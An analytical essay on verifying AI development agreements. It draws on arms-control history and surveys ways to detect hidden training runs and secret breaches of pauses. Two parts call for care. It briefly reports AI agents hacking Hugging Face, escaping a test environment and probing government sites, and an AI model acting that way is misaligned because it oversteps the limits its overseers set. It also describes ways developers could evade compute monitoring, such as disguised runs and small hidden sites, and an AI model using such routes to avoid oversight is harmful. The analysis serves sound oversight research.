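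The fourth case is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. In 2018 Dan Coats, then the US director of national intelligence, explained how Russia had developed a banned cruise missile after the treaty's inspections ended in 2001. Russia first tested the missile beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for some missiles meant for ships or aircraft. It then tested the same missile at shorter range from a mobile launcher, so each kind of test could look legal by itself.

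Testing began in the late 2000s. The United States raised the matter with Russia in 2013 and publicly accused it of a violation in 2014. Russia denied the violation and went on to deploy the missile. The United States left the treaty in 2019, five years after its public accusation.

Defectors supplied important evidence in both the Soviet and Iraqi cases. Both cases eventually became public, so they can't show what share of violations are never detected. They do show that a detection probability can mislead if it doesn't specify a time period. The Soviet biological programme had a 100 percent probability of eventual detection, but it ran for well over a decade before a senior insider revealed it.

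### What happens after detection?

Russia deployed the missile even though American intelligence had already detected it. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US arms control agency, had warned of this problem decades earlier. Iklé (1960) argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* that the risk of detection won't deter a government unless it fears consequences that outweigh its gains. He developed the point in a 1961 article, "After Detection—What?", which Roberts (2001) quotes at length in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question*. Iklé wrote that even a very high chance of being caught won't stop a government that expects to prevent the response, get around it or live with it.

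Iklé doubted that world opinion would do much, because "memory is so short". He expected economic sanctions to work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones, and thought the injured country might drop sanctions to protect policies it cared about more. He divided military responses into restorative and punitive ones. A restorative response puts the injured country back where it would have been without the treaty, for example by building the weapons it had given up. A punitive response goes further and leaves the violator worse off than if it had complied.

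Becker's arithmetic supports Iklé's preference for punishment. Suppose a violator gains 10 if it escapes notice, and a restorative response wipes out that gain if it is caught. If p is the probability of detection, its average gain is 10 × (1 − p), which is positive unless detection is certain. If the response also imposes a loss of 10, the violator no longer gains on average once p reaches 50 percent. Inspections can also deter violations by reducing the gain, an effect that *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections* (1989) includes in its model. For example, a country that has to hide its missiles may be unable to train with them properly.

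Iklé said that a country that punishes a violation would have to accept higher military spending and the risk of a faster arms race. Within weeks of leaving the INF Treaty in 2019, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile of its own, a response closer to restorative than punitive. A critical paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that the United States is generally reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process.

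Roberts adds two difficulties that Iklé didn't foresee. When many countries belong to a treaty, most may not feel threatened by a particular violation. Middle Eastern governments, he writes, showed little interest in North Korea's nuclear violations, and East Asian governments showed little in Iraq's. Foreign governments had also come to distrust American evidence, partly because the Reagan administration failed to persuade them that the Soviet Union and its allies were using chemical and biological weapons in Asia. Roberts suspects that some of them found it easier to argue about the evidence than to join the penalties.

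Even so, Roberts is less pessimistic than Iklé. By 2001 there were specialised inspectorates and more experience with sanctions, and he cites the American negotiator Robert Gallucci's view that sanctions helped to influence North Korea in the 1990s.

### How much detection is enough?

No inspection system catches everything, so negotiators have to decide how much undetected cheating they could tolerate. American officials in the 1970s asked for "adequate" verification, and the Reagan administration later demanded "effective" verification, which sounded stricter. Paul Nitze, one of Reagan's senior arms control advisers, explained that this meant the United States should be able to detect a militarily significant violation early enough to deny the other side any benefit from it. His test allows small violations to go undetected, but it counts finding a significant violation too late as a failure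 of verification.

Deciding which violations are significant, and how early they must be detected, takes political judgement. Daley draws this point from Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. His example is muffling an underground test by setting off the bomb in a large cavity, which could weaken the seismic signal. Opponents of a test ban assumed that a cheater would find suitable geology and build the cavity successfully, and said that any remaining chance of evasion was unacceptable. Supporters pointed to how hard the method would be to carry out and how much a country would lose if caught. The science limited what either side could plausibly claim, but governments still had to decide how much risk to accept.

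When a government rejects an agreement, "we couldn't verify it" is a weak explanation on its own. It may be true, or the government may have chosen a standard that no agreement could meet. Better instruments don't settle such disputes either. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) observed in 1985 that political progress can reverse almost overnight, even though technical problems stay solved once they are solved.

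### Inspectors can see too much

Giving inspectors more access would improve detection, but a country may have good reasons to refuse even if it isn't cheating. Inspectors who look for banned weapons on a military base also learn how to attack the base. Coe and Vaynman argue that this problem is the main reason arms control is so rare.

Their model has one country that might secretly arm and another that monitors it. In each period, a secret effort succeeds with probability λ, and success is impossible to hide. If the effort hasn't yet succeeded, monitoring reveals it with probability p. Leaving out a small adjustment for delay, the first country has no reason to cheat if

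[λ + p(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here S is what the two sides save by having a deal, which is also the most the monitoring country can offer as a reward for compliance. G is how much better off the other country would be with the new weapons than if it were caught, and k is the cost of trying to build them. Suppose S is 20, G is 50 and k is 1. If a secret effort has a 10 percent chance of success in each period, monitoring must catch it at least 11 percent of the time. The required p rises to 31 percent when the chance of success is 20 percent, and to 92 percent when it is 40 percent. Monitoring therefore has to be much more reliable when a country can arm quickly.

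There is also a limit to how much access a deal can allow. Beyond some point, the monitoring country learns so much that it would rather attack, or start an arms race from a stronger position, than keep the deal. If that point comes at the access needed for a p of 60 percent, the first two deals in the example are possible and the third isn't. When access reveals only whether the monitored country is complying, the limit disappears, and Coe and Vaynman show that some deal is always possible, even with imperfect monitoring.

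Iraq is their starkest example. Inspectors needed to enter Saddam's palaces and question the security office that had hidden his weapons programmes. That office also ran his personal protection, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, so he obstructed the inspectors for his own safety. American officials took this as a sign that he had weapons to hide. The model can't fully capture that mistake, because it assumes that monitoring never produces a false alarm.

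The INF Treaty shows how better inspection design can make violations easier to detect without exposing more secrets. In the early 1980s the United States demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The final treaty allowed much more limited access. At one factory, the Americans proposed a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the gate was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones.

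### When legal and illegal activity look alike

Some technologies need more intrusive checks than others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) sorted 24 military technologies by how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use and by how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. The second feature matters because inspecting something used everywhere exposes more secrets. The table gives examples of their findings.

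| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use is easy to recognise | Long-range ballistic missiles: few obstacles to a deal | Warships and aircraft: deals rely on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| Military use is hard to recognise | Nuclear material: deals need intrusive inspections, and countries accept them | Cyber weapons and modern satellites: almost no deals |

Nuclear inspections are a favourable case because they reveal little about a country's other military forces, such as its tanks or aircraft. Inspectors have to go inside a nuclear plant because the same plant can make fuel for a power station or a bomb. In 1967, West German officials worried that inspectors would steal nuclear know-how, but they raised no wider military concern.

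Satellites became harder to control through treaties in the 1970s as they took on more military and commercial jobs. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle. The United States refused and struggled to find a way to prove the shuttle was harmless.

A large data centre is easier to see than a biological laboratory, but a permitted training run and a banned one can use the same chips in the same building. Those chips may also serve banks, scientists and intelligence agencies, so a close inspection could reveal far more than whether the run was legal. Vaynman and Volpe's results suggest that any AI agreement between rivals would run into trouble if it depended on inspections inside data centres.

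### Daley's feedback loop

Daley imagines such an agreement between the United States and China. Each country would declare in advance any training run above a compute threshold, and a joint body would check computing records against lists of chips. He assumes that both governments want early warning of what the other is doing, but concedes that a country expecting a small lead to become permanent would not want this.

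He takes three warnings from arms control: access exposes secrets, better analysis makes inspectors better spies, and politics determines what counts as adequate verification. His own claim is that these problems make one another worse. A government afraid of espionage shares less data, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the deal in the other country use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which make the first government more afraid of espionage.

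AI could speed up this loop. A tool that finds signs of a hidden training run in computing records might also reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's chips are. Governments would have to worry about what future tools could extract from records they hand over today. More efficient training methods could also let a developer build the kind of model the agreement was meant to cover while staying under the threshold.

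Daley infers the loop by reasoning and doesn't document a complete example of it. Some of Coe and Vaynman's history suggests the opposite. Satellites let the superpowers count missile silos without inspections, which helped make the 1972 limits on nuclear missiles possible, and the factory-gate sensor reduced the fear of espionage. Better monitoring can therefore make more agreements possible when it provides more assurance without exposing more secrets.

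Daley's own proposals aim for this. He wants monitoring systems that let the inspected side verify what inspectors collected and kept, and joint trials of how easily cheaters could evade those systems. He is firmest about timing. He writes that a regime "provides information, not a warning" if it detects a banned run only after someone has trained and copied the model. He therefore wants checks during training and penalties that both sides have agreed in advance.

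### Companies are not countries

Most AI safety commitments come from companies, and a government has more power over a company than over a rival state. A court can order a developer to hand over documents, make its managers testify under oath and punish them if they refuse. A country can withdraw its cooperation, as Russia did in 2023 when it suspended its part in the transparency process of the New START nuclear treaty (American Academy of Arts and Sciences, *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*). Courts also make it easier to answer Iklé's question of what happens after a violation is detected. Where the law allows, a judge can fine a developer more than it gained from the breach, and the developer cannot veto the fine.

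Access is also less dangerous for a company than for a state, because a regulator isn't trying to overthrow the developer it inspects and can face penalties for leaking trade secrets. Some of the trade-off remains, since the developer may still fear that hackers or competitors will obtain what it shares. Verification methods too weak to catch a government might still catch a company. Scher and Thiergart designed the methods in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) to withstand well-resourced governments, but they note that many would also work for domestic rules on companies.

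Refusing an inspection can itself count against a developer. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that nuclear inspectors may presume a violation when a country won't cooperate, and that an AI agreement could make refusal a violation in its own right. A regulator should be careful about presuming a violation, since American officials wrongly inferred that Saddam Hussein was hiding banned weapons when he kept inspectors out of his palaces. If refusal is itself a violation, the regulator doesn't have to guess what the developer is hiding.

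Insiders at AI companies can probably also report violations more easily than weapons scientists could. Pasechnik had to flee his country to describe his work. SB 53 protects some AI employees who report violations to California's Attorney General.

Subpoenas, however, are most useful when an investigator already has some idea what to look for. Intelligence services with satellites and thousands of staff watched the Soviet Union and Iraq and still missed major programmes. New York's AI oversight office, by comparison, made its first full-time hire in September 2026.

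AI developers also have nothing quite like plutonium to count. Taking 8 kilograms of plutonium from a store leaves it 8 kilograms short, but copying model weights leaves the original in place. A compute threshold can serve as a significant quantity, but regulators would have to keep revising it because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same computation. None of the AI laws in California, New York or the EU sets a target for the probability or speed of detecting a breach.

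Courts lose their advantages across national borders. California can't easily compel testimony from a laboratory in Beijing, and a government that sees AI as a race may protect its own developers or order a secret training run. Other governments would then have to rely on spies, satellites and whatever inspections that government would accept.

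## Could a training run above a compute threshold be hidden?

A training run large enough to cross the thresholds in current laws can occupy thousands of chips for months. Those chips need a building, electricity, cooling and staff, so a large run leaves plenty of evidence. Whether a regulator sees any of it before the run ends depends on the run's size and location.

In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) assumes that Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, works at 40 percent of its top speed during training. At that speed, reaching California's threshold of 10^26 operations in 90 days would take about 16,000 H100s. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts (MW), so 16,000 would draw about 21 MW. The table repeats the calculation for other thresholds. Its top and bottom rows come from *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and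 Barten, 2026), which compares four proposed international agreements that would ban training above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations.

| Threshold (operations) | H100s needed to reach it in 90 days | Power draw |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 (strictest proposed ban) | 160 | 0.2 MW |
| 10^25 (EU AI Act) | 1,600 | 2 MW |
| 10^26 (California) | 16,000 | 21 MW |
| 10^27 (loosest proposed bans) | 160,000 | 210 MW |

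A developer that took two years over the same run would need only about an eighth as many chips at a time.

### Three ways to break a compute rule

A known developer could report a run but understate its size, carry out an undeclared run in a data centre the regulator knows about, or train in one the regulator doesn't know about. Each breach leaves different evidence with different people.

| Breach | Main evidence | Who holds it | Does it appear before training ends? |
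|---|---|---|---|
| Under-reported run | Training logs, saved versions of the model, computing bills | The developer, its staff and any cloud provider | It exists from the first day, but a regulator has to ask for it or get a tip |
| Undeclared run in a declared data centre | Power use, network traffic, records on the chips | The operator, and inspectors if they have installed meters | Yes, if inspectors monitor continuously |
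| Undeclared data centre | Chip sales, construction, cooling equipment, electricity use | Chip makers, utilities, satellite companies, intelligence agencies | Often, because construction comes before training, but small sites are hard to recognise |

Today's reporting duties most directly address under-reporting, which is largely a matter of paperwork. If the developer rents its chips, the cloud provider has an independent record of how many it used and for how long. Seferis and Fist studied whether cloud providers could detect customers who split up or modify a job to avoid regulation. They concluded that a method based on what providers can realistically observe would detect these customers efficiently, but warned that AI workloads may change in ways that undermine the method.

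A developer that owns its data centres has no such outside witness, so the regulator depends on the developer's own records and on employees willing to talk. Once the developer releases the model, outsiders may suspect from its performance that it took more computing than reported, but by then training is over. If the company uses the model only internally, outsiders may never see how it performs.

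### The six layers and the weakest link

Baker and colleagues organise verification around the same three breaches, plus a fourth in which a developer honestly declares a run that breaks a rule and hopes nobody checks. They describe six "layers" of verification. Three are technical: security features built into chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure physical signs such as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence agencies.

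A complete layer would cover all four breaches by itself, so each additional layer gives inspectors another chance to catch the same breach. But a violator needs only one poorly watched route. Baker and colleagues conclude that a regime's overall detection probability is roughly that of its least-watched route.

Suppose inspectors have the following chances of detecting each breach within a year of its start:

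- under-reported run: 90 percent
- undeclared run in a declared data centre: 80 percent
- undeclared data centre: 20 percent

A developer trying not to get caught will choose the undeclared data centre, so the regime's detection probability is 20 percent, even though the average of the three is 63 percent. Better meters that raise the 80 percent to 99 percent would not change that. A new method that independently finds 30 percent of undeclared data centres would raise the 20 percent to 44 percent, because the chance of escaping both methods is 0.8 × 0.7, or 56 percent. The improvement would be smaller if both methods relied on the same evidence, such as the same satellite images.

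Baker and colleagues call this an approximation. A violator might combine small breaches on several routes, and the least-watched route may also be the most expensive. Suppose a secret run is worth $200 million to a developer, which would lose $400 million if caught. In a declared data centre, with an 80 percent chance of detection, the developer would lose $120 million on average. An undeclared data centre has only a 20 percent chance of detection, but if building it costs an extra $150 million, the developer would still lose $30 million on average, so a 20 percent chance of detection is enough to deter the breach.

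Many of the devices in the technical layers don't exist yet, and Baker and colleagues expect that capable opponents could get around these layers until researchers make substantial progress. Security features on chips have a mixed record. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. If inspectors had to replace 4 million H100s because of a similar flaw, it would cost $120 billion at $30,000 per chip. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need much less preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against a small, loyal team.

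### Shavit's proposal to sample chips

Much of this research builds on Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, which borrows from nuclear inspections the idea of checking a random sample. (Chinchilla was a language model.) The system would work in four steps:

1. At random moments, each chip saves a copy of the piece of the model it is working on. It also stores a short digital fingerprint that matches only that copy.
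2. The developer keeps a full record of each training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random, check them for tampering and read the fingerprints. The developer must produce a training record that accounts for each one, and the inspectors test whether the record is genuine.
4. Governments track chips from the factory onwards, so that inspectors know which chips they are sampling from.

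The developer's data and model can stay confidential for most of this process, which reduces the secrecy problem that has held back arms control.

Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100s and uses some of them for a 30-day run of just under 10^25 operations. Shavit conservatively assumes that the chips work at full speed, so the run needs only about 3,800 of them. If each chip saves a copy of the weights in its memory every ten days on average, 95 percent of them will hold at least one copy by the end of the month. That is 3.6 percent of the company's chips, so inspectors would have to check 62 chips at random each month for a 90 percent chance of finding one with a copy. Shavit's own figure for a run of this size is 771 chips a year.

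Larger runs are easier to catch because they use more chips. At the same company, inspectors looking for a run of about 10^26 operations would need to check only 60 chips a year. For a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, they would need to check about 24,000, nearly a quarter of the company's chips.

Shavit also estimated how many inspectors it would take to find a run of 10^25 operations anywhere in the world. The estimate was 232, assuming a world stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and 1,000 chips checked per inspector each year. The IAEA had 280 active inspectors in 2021. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a current stock of 20.2 million AI chips, which would double the estimate if Shavit's other assumptions held.

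The 90 percent is the chance of detecting a run within 30 days of its end, which may be too late to prevent the harm. For earlier warning, Shavit suggests that inspectors could sample continuously and look for runs that have reached only a fraction of the threshold, which would mean checking more chips. The calculation also covers only runs at least twice as large as the threshold, so a developer that exceeded the limit by 10 percent would face a much lower risk of detection.

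Shavit presented the system as a set of problems for others to solve. Many existing chips lack the necessary security features, and inspectors have no simple way to distinguish AI training from scientific work such as climate modelling. Shavit also had no proven test for fake training records. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) addresses this last problem. Earlier tests had to withstand only forgers who used less computing than the original training run. The 2023 paper requires a test to withstand any forger with a feasible amount of computing. One of its defences makes developers commit to the order of their training data in advance.

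### Monitoring a declared data centre

More recent research tries to avoid relying on the chips, because the operator controls them. The design in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) would record fingerprints of all the data entering and leaving a data centre. The operator would later have to show that its declared work accounts for that traffic. The design deliberately does not address undeclared data centres.

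Electricity use can also reveal training. During a large run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, so the site's power draw rises and falls about once a second. Answering users' questions with a finished model, known as inference, produces a less regular pattern. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a power meter at the entrance to a data centre and wrote software to look for the training rhythm. In five-minute readings, the software detected at least 96 percent of undisguised runs and misclassified other work as training 1 percent of the time.

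A false alarm rate of 1 percent would produce about three false alarms a day at every site, so the researchers also combined readings over 24 hours. This reduced false alarms to about one a day for every thousand sites, and the software still caught at least 87 percent of the best-disguised runs within the day. But for 25 of the 200 runs under the most effective disguise, the evidence didn't accumulate, so watching for longer wouldn't have helped. In a small experiment, that disguise nearly doubled the computing needed to train a model to the same standard.

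These results come from simulated data centres, and real ones may be noisier. The software detects a rhythm without identifying what the chips are calculating, so other repetitive work could set it off. An alarm would therefore be a reason to investigate, as it is for nuclear inspectors.

Sensors closer to the chip can respond much faster. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current sensor to a single chip's power supply and trained software to flag anything that didn't look like permitted work. The software caught all 188 bursts of hidden training in the main test, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

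If each of 10,000 chips in a large data centre had that false alarm rate, inspectors would get about 27,000 false alarms a day, which would be unmanageable. A large run uses many chips at once, so inspectors could wait until hundreds of sensors went off together, but Kimpson tested only one chip and a very small model. The method also depends on an accurate recording of permitted work. If that recording is flawed, the monitor can miss training without any sign of a problem. Inspectors can find some flaws by running a known training job and checking whether the alarm sounds, but Kimpson found that this doesn't reveal all of them.

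The chips' own activity counters are a cheaper source of data. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) tested this approach on 93 training jobs, 59 of them disguised as other work. Kimpson cites a detector of this kind that was right 98 percent of the time overall but caught only 43 percent of one type of disguised training. Inspectors would also have to trust counters inside the operator's machines.

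If a data centre has permission to train models, inspectors also need to know how much training it does. Power readings are much worse for measuring this. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured how much the energy used by a calculation can vary on Nvidia's A100 chips. They found that, in the worst case, a power reading alone couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the machine's declared capacity. (The figure can exceed 100 percent because chips do some kinds of arithmetic faster than others.) This upper limit is deliberately cautious, but they also showed that hidden work of at least 41 percent was possible in practice.

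With extra checks, such as re-running the declared work under observation, the limit fell to 5.9 percent. In a large data centre, that is still a lot of computation. A cluster that could just reach California's threshold in 90 days at 40 percent of its top speed could perform at most about 2.5 × 10^26 operations in that time. If the A100 figure applied to its chips, 5.9 percent of that would be 1.5 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold.

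If regulators had sensors in place, they could expect to notice most large undeclared runs in declared data centres during training. They would first need permission to install the sensors, and then evidence that the methods work on thousands of real chips.

### Finding an undeclared data centre

Inspectors can only meter chips they know about. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcing a compute limit into three tasks: making sure monitored chips are used within the rules, keeping new chips out of unmonitored places, and finding existing hidden chips. They argue that finding hidden chips is the first task to fail as the threshold falls.

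Monitoring known chips doesn't become fundamentally harder when the threshold falls, because inspectors can watch each one. Tracking new chips is feasible because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the special memory they need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced machines for printing them. But a hidden data centre becomes harder to distinguish from an ordinary building as it gets smaller.

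Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that analysts can reliably find data centres above about 10 MW in satellite images. A 10 MW site has roughly the computing capacity of 10,000 H100 chips and needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a fairly small building. The cooling for a site with the capacity of 1,000 H100s resembles that of a hospital or hotel, and a site with the capacity of 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

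A three-month run at California's threshold would need a site above this limit unless it were split across several sites. A three-month run at the EU's threshold would need only about 2 MW, so analysts could easily miss it.

The 10 MW figure is based on one open study, in which image-recognition software found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below it. Four sites are too few to establish a lower limit, and Koopmanschap and Barten say that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller ones. Their estimate also assumes that nobody is trying to conceal the data centre. They say that if someone is, inspectors can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although a site of 100,000 would be difficult to conceal.

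Chip sales provide separate evidence. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving around a million unaccounted for. If those were all H100s, they could fill about 60 clusters of the size needed to reach California's threshold in 90 days. Most are probably scattered among small owners, so 60 is closer to an upper limit than an estimate of hidden capacity.

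Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. The Epoch AI data used by Koopmanschap and Barten located only 15 percent of the 20.2 million chips. Epoch AI has since expanded its public map, and estimates that the map covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that many sites below 100 MW may be too obscure to find, and that even a well-mapped data centre may reveal nothing about who uses it.

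Epoch AI works from public sources and isn't looking for breaches, so a government could do better. It could require owners to declare their chips and then concentrate on undeclared ones. It might also find a large site before training begins, because satellites can photograph construction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends such images as an independent check on building permits and company statements.

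### Looking for small sites on the power grid

A developer may not need one large building, because researchers have found ways to train a model across many small sites that exchange updates only occasionally. Parshall asks whether the American power grid could reveal such sites. The smallest site in the analysis has 16 H100-equivalents, the most that one proposed treaty would allow without registration. With cooling, it draws about 26 kilowatts (kW), as much as 20 American households.

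Parshall finds that a site of this size would stand out on an ordinary home's meter, and usually on a business meter of its own, because it uses a lot of power day and night. American utilities already look for smaller loads. For example, Sacramento's utility gave police searching for cannabis growers lists of customers who averaged more than 3.8 kW.

A larger test comes from British Columbia, where Parshall estimates that about 4,000 cannabis farms were stealing electricity at the peak, each drawing 20 to 40 kW. The utility compared the power entering each part of its network with the power its customers paid for, and eventually reduced theft by more than 80 percent. The comparison with AI is imperfect because theft leaves a gap between supply and bills, and an AI developer that paid for its electricity would not.

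Grid data can't isolate a small site that shares a meter with a much larger electricity user. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American sites use enough electricity to mask a 16-chip site in this way. A training run of 10^26 operations over two years would need about 131 of these 16-chip sites, so a visit to a random one of the 235,000 would have about a 1 in 1,800 chance of finding one. Parshall calculates that inspectors would need roughly 5,300 visits over the two years for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

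| Size of run (operations) | 16-chip sites needed | Visits a year for a 95% chance | Visits a year in Parshall's worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 13 | 24,000 | 40,000 |
| 10^26 | 131 | 2,600 | 6,700 |
| 10^27 | 1,313 | 270 | 800 |

The US workplace safety agency, OSHA, carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. An inspectorate of that size could therefore find a network running 10^26 operations, even in the worst case. It might miss a network running 10^25 operations, because that network would have too few sites to find.

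These estimates depend on several assumptions:

- Inspectors can trust the data from the grid and from customers' meters. That is reasonable for an American regulator working in the United States, but not for one investigating a rival country.
- Every site gets its electricity from the grid.
- An inspector who visits the right address always finds the site. If inspectors missed half the sites they visited, they would need about twice as many visits.
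- A separate system of inspections already covers declared data centres.

Inspectors may also find a run only when it is almost complete. If they visit at a steady rate, a 95 percent chance of finding a site over two years means about a 78 percent chance in the first year. Parshall chose two years because, under a treaty that slowed AI progress, a longer run wouldn't be worth starting. At today's pace of progress, the longest worthwhile run is about four and a half months. To do the same training in that time, a developer would need about five times as many chips at once, and so about five times as many sites. The shorter time and the larger number of sites roughly cancel out, so a similar number of visits a year would give the same chance of finding a site before the run ended.

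Finding one site wouldn't stop the others, though it would give investigators equipment to examine and people to question. Parshall also points out that a network of 130 sites needs technicians, electricians and internet providers, any of whom might talk.

### Better algorithms weaken a fixed threshold

A compute threshold is useful only if it separates dangerous models from harmless ones, and the threshold needed to do so drops as training becomes more efficient. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the training compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

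Suppose a model with a dangerous ability takes 10^26 operations to train today, or 16,000 H100s for 90 days. If the compute required falls by a factor of 3 each year, a developer could train an equally capable model with about 5,400 H100s next year and 1,800 the year after. At that rate, the site would drop below the satellite limit within about five months. If the compute required falls by a factor of 60 each year, 270 H100s would be enough after one year, and five H100s would be enough after two.

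The range is so wide partly because efficiency is hard to measure. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), for example, takes a model that was among the best of its time, finds later models that match it with less training compute, and fits a line through the results. This requires at least three comparable models. The starting models covered too narrow a range of sizes to show whether progress is equally fast for small and large runs. A regulator planning several years ahead would therefore have little idea how quickly its threshold will become outdated.

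If the regulator leaves the threshold at 10^26, developers will eventually be able to build the dangerous model legally without reporting it. Lowering the threshold will bring the model back under the rule, but many more companies will have to report and inspectors will have to look for much smaller sites. In Parshall's calculations, cutting the size of the run from 10^26 to 10^25 operations increases the number of visits about ninefold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also warns that training across many sites could make the largest runs harder to detect physically within a decade, though it is unclear whether models trained this way can keep up with the best ones.

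Researchers also disagree about whether compute is a good measure of danger. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) describes three camps: some support compute thresholds if governments design them well, some reject them as a poor proxy for risk, and others would use them only alongside more direct measures. A regulator could, for example, combine training compute with evaluation results, but it would then have to check the evaluations too.

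How much the erosion matters depends on what the rule is for. If a government mainly wants to know about the most powerful new models, it can raise the threshold as those models grow. Shavit expects runs at that scale to remain detectable with few samples. If it wants to stop anyone from building a model with a particular dangerous ability, it has to keep lowering the threshold, and detection becomes less likely each time. Baker and colleagues think such a permanent ban is probably unworkable. They would instead use verification to ensure that governments understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. Governments that need more time could also restrict chip production or large experiments on training methods, but Baker and colleagues warn that this would be costly.

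## Could a secret breach of a pause be caught in time?

A developer can promise to pause a model's public release, its use inside the company, its training, or the research that would lead to the next model. Anyone can check a pause on release, because the public would notice a new model on sale. Internal use, training and research happen on the developer's own computers, so an outsider who sees no new product can't tell whether the company has stopped work or is secretly gaining a lead.

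A limited release is harder to check than a full one. At the start of September 2026, OpenAI planned to offer its Astra model first to a small group that included the US government and companies in its cybersecurity programme. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI declined to name the organisations. If a pause allows exceptions for selected partners, checking which models are on sale is not enough to tell whether the developer is complying.

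### What outsiders knew about OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI stopped or slowed parts of its work several times in the summer of 2026, after its agents hacked Hugging Face in July. On 7 August it said it would slow the development of Astra, which might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. The framework required the slowdown, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A White House official said that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration. Axios thought this might be the first time a leading laboratory had committed to slowing one of its own models over hacking risks. (Anthropic had earlier promised to pause training in some circumstances, a promise it has since removed.)

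On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as was a significant share of the work on Astra.

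Exactly what OpenAI stopped is unclear. A spokesperson told Fortune that "everything was paused after Hugging Face". OpenAI's written account is narrower. Besides the two-week pause, it describes halting research runs in which models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then restarting some under new controls. An inspector would have needed to know which models, kinds of training and computers the pause covered. A power meter might not have helped much, because the company was still running smaller training jobs and evaluations.

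The second pause followed another escape. On 20 September, an agent got out of a test environment and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to the Chinese newspaper 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). The public found out on 25 September, when OpenAI announced that it had paused training, evaluations and tool use for its latest models. ChatGPT kept running normally, so customers had no way of noticing the pause.

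Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". That condition depends on the company's own confidence, so even an outsider who learned that training had restarted would struggle to show that this was a breach.

OpenAI may well have done everything it described. Astra came out weeks late, and the company later said that the September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. But the release would also have been late if OpenAI had kept training and only delayed the launch. OpenAI's own staff and anyone who supplied its computers were best placed to confirm the pauses. If the company had continued work that its framework ruled out, it might have broken SB 53, but California's Attorney General would have had to learn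 of the work before enforcing the law.

### A pause between two rivals

A pause does little good if a breach is discovered only after the violator has gained a decisive lead. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, models how much monitoring two countries that agree to pause would need to catch a breach before then. Some of the model's numbers come from scenarios by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

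One country leads and the other is six months behind. During the pause both stop making their models more capable and continue safety research. Either could secretly resume. The agreement then works as follows:

1. The leader proposes a level of monitoring. If the follower refuses, both countries race.
2. If the follower accepts, each country pays for the monitoring and then chooses whether to pause or secretly advance.
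3. If one of them advances, evidence of the breach reaches its rival at an average rate of m findings per month.
4. If a finding arrives within the response window, which lasts w months, the rival restarts its own programme and both race. If none arrives in time, the breach succeeds.

Findings arrive at random, so the chance that none turns up within w months is exp(−mw). The detection probability is therefore

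p = 1 − exp(−mw)

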